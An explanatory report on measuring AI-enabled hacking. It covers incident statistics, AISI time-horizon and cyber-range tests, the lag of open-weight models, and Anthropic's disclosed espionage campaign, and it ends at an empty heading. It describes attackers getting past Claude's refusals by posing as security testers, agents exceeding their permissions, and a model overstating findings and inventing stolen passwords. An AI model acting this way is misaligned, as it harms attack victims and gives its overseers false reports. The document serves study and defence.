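# Is AI progress accelerating AI-enabled hacking, and how can the trend be measured?

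## What counts as AI-enabled hacking and what "accelerating" means

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence models to break into computer systems, or to help a person who is breaking in. Most are general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write code as readily as prose. As soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022, security researchers expected criminals to use such models, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that hardly anyone had reported concrete evidence of this before early 2024. Later in 2024, OpenAI and Google described attempts to use their models to debug malicious software and deceive people. In 2025, Google's analysts found the first malicious programs that call on a language model while they run. By November 2026, a public list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026),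 contained 289 reported attacks.

Over the same years, the models became much better at hacking in tests. Better models may have led to more attacks, but the number of reports can also grow because investigators look harder or newspapers take an interest. "Accelerating" also has at least three meanings, and the same data can fit some of them and not others.

### Basic terms

Many break-ins start from a vulnerability, while others start from a stolen password or a deceived employee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science backed by some thirty governments, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit to compromise a system's security. The program's maker can fix the vulnerability with a patch, and attackers then race to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. In *International AI Safety Report*, an interim update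 to the same review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the time defenders have to install a patch had shrunk to days in some cases.

An intrusion is access to a system without its owner's permission. It becomes a breach when the owner loses data or control. Verizon, the telecoms company, uses a stricter definition in its yearly study of breaches. It counts a breach only when it can confirm that data reached someone unauthorised, and it calls the wider class of security events "incidents". The choice of unit greatly affects the measured growth. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures from Verizon's 2025 and 2026 editions in which incidents rose about 40%, from 22,052 to more than 31,000, while confirmed breaches rose about 80%, from 12,195 to more than 22,000.

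"Attack" is an even looser term, since an attack may fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects published estimates that are hard to reconcile. The security firm Check Point reported an average of 1,925 attacks per organisation per week in early 2025. Another firm, Cyble, reported 600 to 800 a month in total, because it counted only attacks claimed by ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Counting every deceptive email or automated scan of a website for weaknesses as an attack would produce an enormous total.

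An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A closed model runs on its maker's computers, where the maker can read the requests and ban the customer, but an attacker can run an open-weight model offline without any company seeing the requests.

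### Capability, use and harm

When people say AI hacking is getting worse, they may mean that models can do more, that attackers are doing more with them, or that victims are losing more, and any one of these can happen without the others.

Capability is the easiest to measure, because the tester sets the task and knows the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Results still depend heavily on the choice of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a system that in 2025 placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Models have improved greatly since then, but the choice of test still matters.

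Criminals take time to adopt a capable new model. Researchers interviewed by the news site Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) named three things that had held them back: restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics that already worked. All three barriers were starting to weaken by July 2026. Open-weight models were approaching closed ones in hacking ability, underground markets were selling models with their safeguards removed, and hackers had grown more comfortable with the tools. Criminal use could therefore jump in a year when the best models hardly improved, because the previous year's abilities had become cheap, or it could lag behind capability for years.

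Harm also depends on the defenders. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software and patched 61%. Attackers and software makers can use the same models to find flaws, and if the makers find and fix them first, better models might mean fewer successful intrusions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates these matters in a table that lists, for each type of threat, the observed trend, what AI can do, and how much AI probably contributed. The report judges that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and deepfakes. Theft of data and credentials also rose steeply, with the volume of data taken by ten large ransomware families up 92.7%. The report considers AI's contribution to this rise limited and probably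 secondary to other causes, although some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. This evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so the judgement on data theft may no longer hold. Still, the example shows that harm nearly doubled in an area where AI was, on the best judgement then available, a minor cause.

### Who, if anyone, is the attacker

In an AI-assisted attack, people use a model for some of the work, such as writing part of the malicious code, translating a technical document or drafting the email that gets the attacker in. In an autonomous attack, AI agents carry out most of the steps without a person directing each one, though a person still chooses the target and may approve the important decisions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described collaboration between humans and AI as the dominant pattern and said there were no known reports of a general-purpose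 system conducting a real attack from end to end. That statement is out of date, and *AI Hacking Incidents* now has a separate class for attacks that the AI ran on its own.

An unauthorised model action is a step an AI model takes on a real system without permission from either the model's operator or the system's owner. No human attacker is involved. The operator wanted something else, perhaps a test result or a finished piece of software, and the agent exceeded its permissions while working on it. The system's owner may find the same traces in the logs as after a criminal break-in. But the threat of prison can't deter an agent, and the number of these events will tend to depend on how many agents are at work and how well their operators contain them. Counting them together with criminal attacks would make both harder to measure.

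Two related kinds of attack are easily confused with AI-enabled hacking. In prompt injection, an outsider can hide instructions on a web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user's interests. A human attacker is involved, but only indirectly. The other kind is an attack *on* an AI system, which need not involve any AI on the attacker's side. More than 20% of organisations in a 2026 IBM study reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, a separate figure from the one for attacks made with AI.

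### Why deepfakes swell the count

That second figure is the headline of IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which reports a 56% increase over the previous year. The study is based on a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the privacy-law blog Alston Privacy. IBM describes the AI-enabled breaches as "mostly deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware", with deepfake impersonation the larger category, so the figure does not mean that AI systems themselves broke into a quarter of the victims' networks.

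A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice or face. In the typical fraud, an employee gets a call from someone who sounds like the finance director and sends the money the caller asks for. No one exploits a vulnerability or breaks into a computer. IBM's UK announcement, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, reports that deepfake impersonation made up 45% of AI-enabled attacks, malware 19% and phishing 17%. If those proportions hold for the whole survey, AI-enabled malware was involved in about 5% of malicious breaches and deepfakes in about 11%.

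In the previous edition, AI figured in 16% of breaches, and 35% of those cases were deepfakes, as quoted in ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. Deepfakes were therefore a little under 6% of all breaches that year, and by this rough comparison their growth accounts for more than half of the rise from 16% to 25%. However, the passage ITPro quotes is about "data breaches", while the 2026 release is about "malicious breaches". If IBM left accidents out of the 2026 base, the percentage would have risen a little even with no change in what attackers did.

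The FBI's figures need the same care. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 had a section on AI for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. About $632 million of that was investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks its AI count may be too low, but the figures are little help in judging whether AI is getting people into computer systems. An analyst can't exclude every deepfake case, though, because a cloned voice can also persuade a help desk to reset a password, which lets an intruder in.

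### Three meanings of "accelerating"

In the first meaning, the yearly increase gets larger, for example from 100 additional attacks last year to 200 this year. In the second, the growth rate rises, say from 50% a year to 100%. In the third, the share of all attacks that involve AI rises. Strictly, a rising share means that AI-assisted attacks are growing faster than the rest, but people often mean this when they say that AI is taking over hacking.

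The invented series below show how the first two come apart.

| Invented series | Attacks in years 1 to 4 | Yearly increases | Yearly growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 100, 200, 400 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Rising growth rate | 100, 150, 300, 900 | 50, 150, 600 | 50%, 100%, 200% |
| Steady addition | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100, 100, 100 | 100%, 50%, 33% |

Steady doubling is exponential growth, which accelerates in the first sense but not in the second. If the number of attacks at time *t* is N = N₀e^(rt), the increase per unit of time is rN, which grows as N grows, while the growth rate, which is that increase divided by N, stays at *r*. On a chart with a logarithmic scale the series is a straight line, and only an upward bend would show acceleration in the second sense. A series can accelerate in the first sense even while its growth rate falls. If attacks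 go from 100 to 200, then 360, then 576 in successive years, the growth rates are 100%, 80% and 60%, but the yearly increases are 100, 160 and 216.

AI's share of attacks can change independently of the other two measures. Suppose that all attacks, with and without AI, total 1,000 every year. In the steady-addition series, AI's share then rises from 10% to 40%, though the series accelerates in neither of the other senses. If all attacks instead start at 1,000 and triple each year, AI's share in the steady-doubling series falls from 10% to about 3%.

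Published figures seldom show acceleration in the second sense. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year, according to Palmer (2026) in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. That is a single growth rate, and at least two are needed to tell whether the rate is changing. IBM's 56% fits the third meaning because it is the relative increase from 16% to 25%.

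The share of attacks that involve AI is hard to measure because someone must decide which attacks count. A working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to groups said to use AI, but a group that uses AI somewhere did not necessarily use it in each attack. The school withdrew the paper after security experts ridiculed it, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. Mengesha and colleagues use a very loose definition that counts any use of AI by an attacker, and on that basis they assume that AI is present in practically all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector. They may well be right, but a share already close to 100% can barely rise, even if AI models do much more of the work in each attack.

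### From attacks to reports

Nobody observes the true number of AI-assisted attacks. What reaches the public has passed through a series of filters, which Mengesha and colleagues set out for AI incidents in general: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it, and a database must then pick it up. The losses multiply. For hacking, a shorter version will do:

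reports = true AI-assisted attacks × share detected × share recognised as using AI × share published

All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Invented case | True attacks | Detected | Recognised as using AI | Published | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| Better recognition, more publication | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 80 |
| More attacks, poorer recognition | 2,000 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 20 |

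In the first row, victims or their security firms notice 400 of the 1,000 attacks. Investigators recognise AI in 80 of those, and 20 reach the public. In the second row, investigators have learned what to look for and editors have become interested, so public reports quadruple while the number of attacks stays the same. In the third row, attacks have doubled, but AI-written code has become so ordinary that investigators recognise it half as often, and the number of public reports stays flat.

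The share of incidents that get reported could plausibly rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes both effects in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. The study suggests that the second effect, which increases under-reporting, is probably much stronger. Figures that AI companies publish about their own enforcement have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

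Undercounting is a much smaller problem when it is constant than when it changes. If the three shares never changed, reports in the first row would be fifty times too few but would still grow at exactly the right rate. That is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare periods rather than trust totals. Changing shares can also create a false appearance of the second kind of acceleration. If attacks grow by a steady 50% a year while recognition rises from 10% to 12% and then to 24%, reports will grow by 80% in the first year and 200% in the next. This effect is limited because no share can exceed 100%. From the invented starting point, better reporting alone could multiply the count by at most fifty.

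The formula also assumes that every report is true and appears only once, and neither assumption is safe. In the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents of all kinds, while a comparable OECD monitor held 9,218, partly because the OECD's software can enter one event several times when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do the whole exercise for breaches at large financial organisations. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year. Verizon's data, which do not record whether AI was involved, had 117 breaches at such organisations in the first year and 50 in the second, although its total for financial firms of all sizes rose by 40%. The researchers attributed the fall at large organisations to noise and to changes in who supplies Verizon with cases, and they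 declined to name a trend.

They also lacked a denominator for hacking. For self-driving cars in the United States, they could divide reported crashes by miles driven. They found that crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the rate per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. That rate is a base rate, which measures how often something happens per opportunity. Hacking has no equivalent of miles driven, because attackers do not declare their attempts and most failures go unrecorded.

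### Who sees which part

Model providers can see how their models are used, including in failed attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, classifies a year of malicious activity by the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. But a provider sees only its own service and may never learn whether an attack worked. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points to cheap open models and to illegal resellers of access to closed ones. Open models leave the provider with no record of use, and resellers can hide who the customer is.

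Victims who notice an attack can see the harm, but they are poorly placed to identify the intruder's tools and may prefer not to report what happened. Incident responders, the specialists who investigate and contain intrusions, can examine the malicious code and the order of events, and sometimes find evidence that the intruder used an AI model. But they see only the cases brought to them, which are not typical. In Verizon's data on large financial organisations, 87% of incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. Mengesha and colleagues think that firms handle lesser incidents internally and call in outsiders when they have lost data. Security firms that monitor networks see more failed attacks, but only those against their own customers.

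Governments receive legally required reports and hold intelligence that no company has. Mengesha and colleagues believe that the authorities to whom banks report breaches may already have enough data to measure the trend, which could not be measured from public sources. Governments publish little of their information in a form that others can count. The newer laws on AI incidents will not fill this gap soon, because the European Union's and California's laws require certain AI companies to report serious events to officials but do not require the officials to publish the reports.

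The company running the agent is the best source of evidence on unauthorised model actions. Its logs can hold every step the model took and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so in this case, unusually, someone could calculate a base rate.

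## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and publishes two main kinds of result. The first is a model's time horizon, which AISI calculates from many short, separate tasks. The second is a model's performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI used the short tasks to estimate how fast models are improving, but by spring 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of them, and the ranges have been more informative since then.

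### How AISI estimates a time horizon

In each short task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Some tasks involve websites, and others involve reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. The full suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They range from tasks that would suit a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that require more than ten years of professional security experience.

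AISI set the length of each task by timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Models then attempt the tasks, and AISI records how often each model succeeds.

The next step turns these success rates into a single length. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute used a method from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

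P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. The analyst finds the *h* and *b* that best fit the model's results and can then read off the length for any success rate. For 80%, the threshold AISI now emphasises, the length is h × 4^(−1/b). If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

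AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The institute estimates that this model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite. The condition matters because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and do well on others that people find hard.

The 16-minute figure also depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. This limit is low, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks recent models would improve with even more. It keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

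For the same reason, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. A skilled attacker could build a better one. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model on a program in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The model found all nine when it ran inside a pipeline with hand-written checks and a collection of ready-made exploits. Without those parts, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. Most of the ability evidently came from the pipeline. Using the same scaffold for every model keeps this effect from distorting AISI's comparisons between models, but the resulting horizons are weak evidence of what a well-equipped group could do with the same model.

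Finally, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at the time of their release and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

T(m) = T₀ × 2^(m/d)

Here *T₀* is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a forecast.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, scored well above either trend.

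A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is about 2.8 for eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth leads to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

The growth rate rises only if the doubling time gets shorter, and the doubling time appears shorter in the second of AISI's two estimates. The institute describes this change as an acceleration, but a revised estimate can differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the models.

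The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months as an upper bound, so the true figure may have been shorter even then. The two estimates also cover different periods. The chart behind the older estimate runs from early 2023, when models could handle tasks of less than ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they could handle more than an hour. The newer estimate uses only data from late 2024 onward. Progress may well have sped up when reasoning models arrived, but an analyst who chooses a starting point after seeing the data can easily pick the period of fastest growth.

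Changes in the task lengths could also affect the estimated doubling time. The older chart used experts' estimates of how long tasks take, while the 2026 analysis used actual timings for over a third of them. Suppose horizons grew from 10 to 80 minutes in two years, which is three doublings, or one every eight months. If new timings then showed that the longer tasks take people twice as long as experts estimated, the final horizon would become 160 minutes without any change in the models. That would be four doublings in two years, or one every six months.

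A fair test would use the same tasks, timings and token limit for every model, then check whether a curve with a bend fits the results clearly better than one without. Some of AISI's checks support the faster rate. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute left out any single model, so the result doesn't depend on one model. METR's results for programming tasks, which use different tests, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. This supports fast growth at a nearly constant rate, with little sign of a further speed-up in that period.

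Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of acceleration because AISI tested them under the same token limit. But they were released in the same month, so they could reflect a single jump, after which growth returns to its old pace from a higher level. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the results showed a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

The short tasks are unlikely to settle it. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, the results don't show how long tasks must be before its success rate drops, so they give a rough minimum for the horizon and almost no maximum.

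### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps. The range AISI has used most, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still gets a score.

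Models improved quickly on such tests even before any of them finished one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 for a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had yet completed the whole attack.

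Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones a few weeks later, in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

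Ten attempts are too few to rank models. If two models had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as six successes to three would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Both models could finish the attack, though, which is enough for some attackers. A model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the victim and cause later attempts to fail.

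Two companies had reached about the same level within weeks of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. If so, a developer can produce a model that is good at hacking without training it for that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and mentions sceptics' point that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a reasonable objection to treating a test score as a forecast of damage, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

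By July, The Last Ones was becoming less useful for testing the best models. Four publicly released closed models had solved it, and the strongest succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no route deliberately left for the attacker to find.

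AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, although AISI thinks more time or different instructions might have helped. This sample is also small, but 12 successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely.

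The newer model was also faster and much cheaper to run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest single run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that those people were building the network, not attacking it.

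For the first time on its ranges, AISI also saw the models treat the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses about it and building their own tools where existing ones fell short.

Several conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The range had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

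The lack of human defenders is probably the most serious gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy. The newer model averaged 100% success on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. It was therefore much better at breaking through a network that nobody was watching, but hardly better at staying hidden. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The NCSC had noted in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

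Zero Energy can't replace the short tasks as a measure of how fast hacking ability is growing. AISI says the range is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so nobody can place the two on one scale and calculate a doubling time. Still, within months OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to completing every one, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. AISI says it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year and sees no sign of progress slowing, but these range results don't show whether the growth rate is constant or rising.

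### How soon open-weight models catch up

All the models discussed so far are closed. AISI also measures how long open-weight models take to reach the same abilities. It tests an open-weight model, finds the closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between the two releases. In July 2026, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

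The July figure came from DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which was then the best open-weight model at hacking. The figure depends a lot on the test. The table also includes two later comparisons.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
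| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Open-weight models did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude Opus model.

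The difference in ability between two models depends on both the lag in months and the speed of progress. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can do tasks a little over half as long as the leading model's, and a model seven months behind about a third as long. The difference would be larger after a sudden jump like the one in April 2026. In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight developers would be able to repeat that jump.

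That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had been announced on 7 April, 100 days before Kimi K3's release on 16 July.

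By other measures, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The agencies also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, making the browser run any code the attacker likes, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. A model can therefore succeed on a range for the first time months before it matches the leaders in reliability.

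The agencies called these results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the results compare the models' maximum ability. The American models' advantage would have been smaller between the publicly available versions.

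Epoch AI measured the lag separately in October 2026 with an index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the gap between today's best open-weight model and the closed models it matches. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, while AISI's lag stays fixed once both models have been released. This may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

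The lag seems to be shorter in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

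Kimi K3.1 Pro nevertheless caught up with the summer's closed models. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first of these ranges Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model solved Zero Energy. These numbers are again too small to rank the two models, but an open-weight model had now reproduced abilities at least close to those of the April jump, which answered AISI's question from July. AISI concluded that the lag between closed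 and open-weight models had broadly held.

### Attackers no provider can see

Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that state-backed hackers were using its coding agent for espionage. It could detect this because the model was closed. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use their copies or recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro had few safeguards to remove, since it refused none of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack on the ranges cost about $42.

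The lag therefore roughly limits how long providers can observe a new kind of attack. From April to late July 2026, an attacker who wanted a model to carry out an attack like The Last Ones by itself needed a closed model, so each step would have passed through the servers of a company able to notice it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the attacker could avoid those companies, though more attempts would fail. A provider's count of malicious users might then fall because attackers had stopped using its models, even while the total number of attacks was rising.

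Size still limits who can run these models in complete privacy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers would have to rent servers or buy access from a hosting company, which might keep records, but they can choose among hosts in many countries.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one will match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast that the best abilities of today's closed models will probably reach open-weight models in 2027.

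## Two attack campaigns run largely by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In two campaigns, AI agents attacked real organisations instead of simulated networks. Anthropic discovered the first, an espionage campaign, in September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. The second began on 25 September 2026, when a criminal used agents to attack online shops. It had about forty times as many targets as the first and perhaps twenty times as many victims. However, the attackers had different aims and investigators found the campaigns in different ways, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from these figures.

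### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed intrusions at "a handful" of them. It believed this was the first documented large-scale attack carried out largely without human intervention. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

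The attackers ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. People chose the targets. The agents then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The agents needed a person's approval before breaking in, before using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before making the final choice of which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the other 10–20%. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation, and the split depends on what one counts. In one of its examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for only about 3–5% of the working time in these examples, but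 they made the most important decisions. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank analysis, calls the agents semi-autonomous and describes the people as supervisors. This may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, months later, still reported no known real attack that an AI system had conducted from end to end.

The model also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approval points may have served partly as quality control.

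Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing legitimate tests. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It could see only the attackers' use of Claude, though it thought attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways. The later study of 832 malicious accounts, by Guru and colleagues, also covers only the use of Claude.

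### Criticism of Anthropic's evidence

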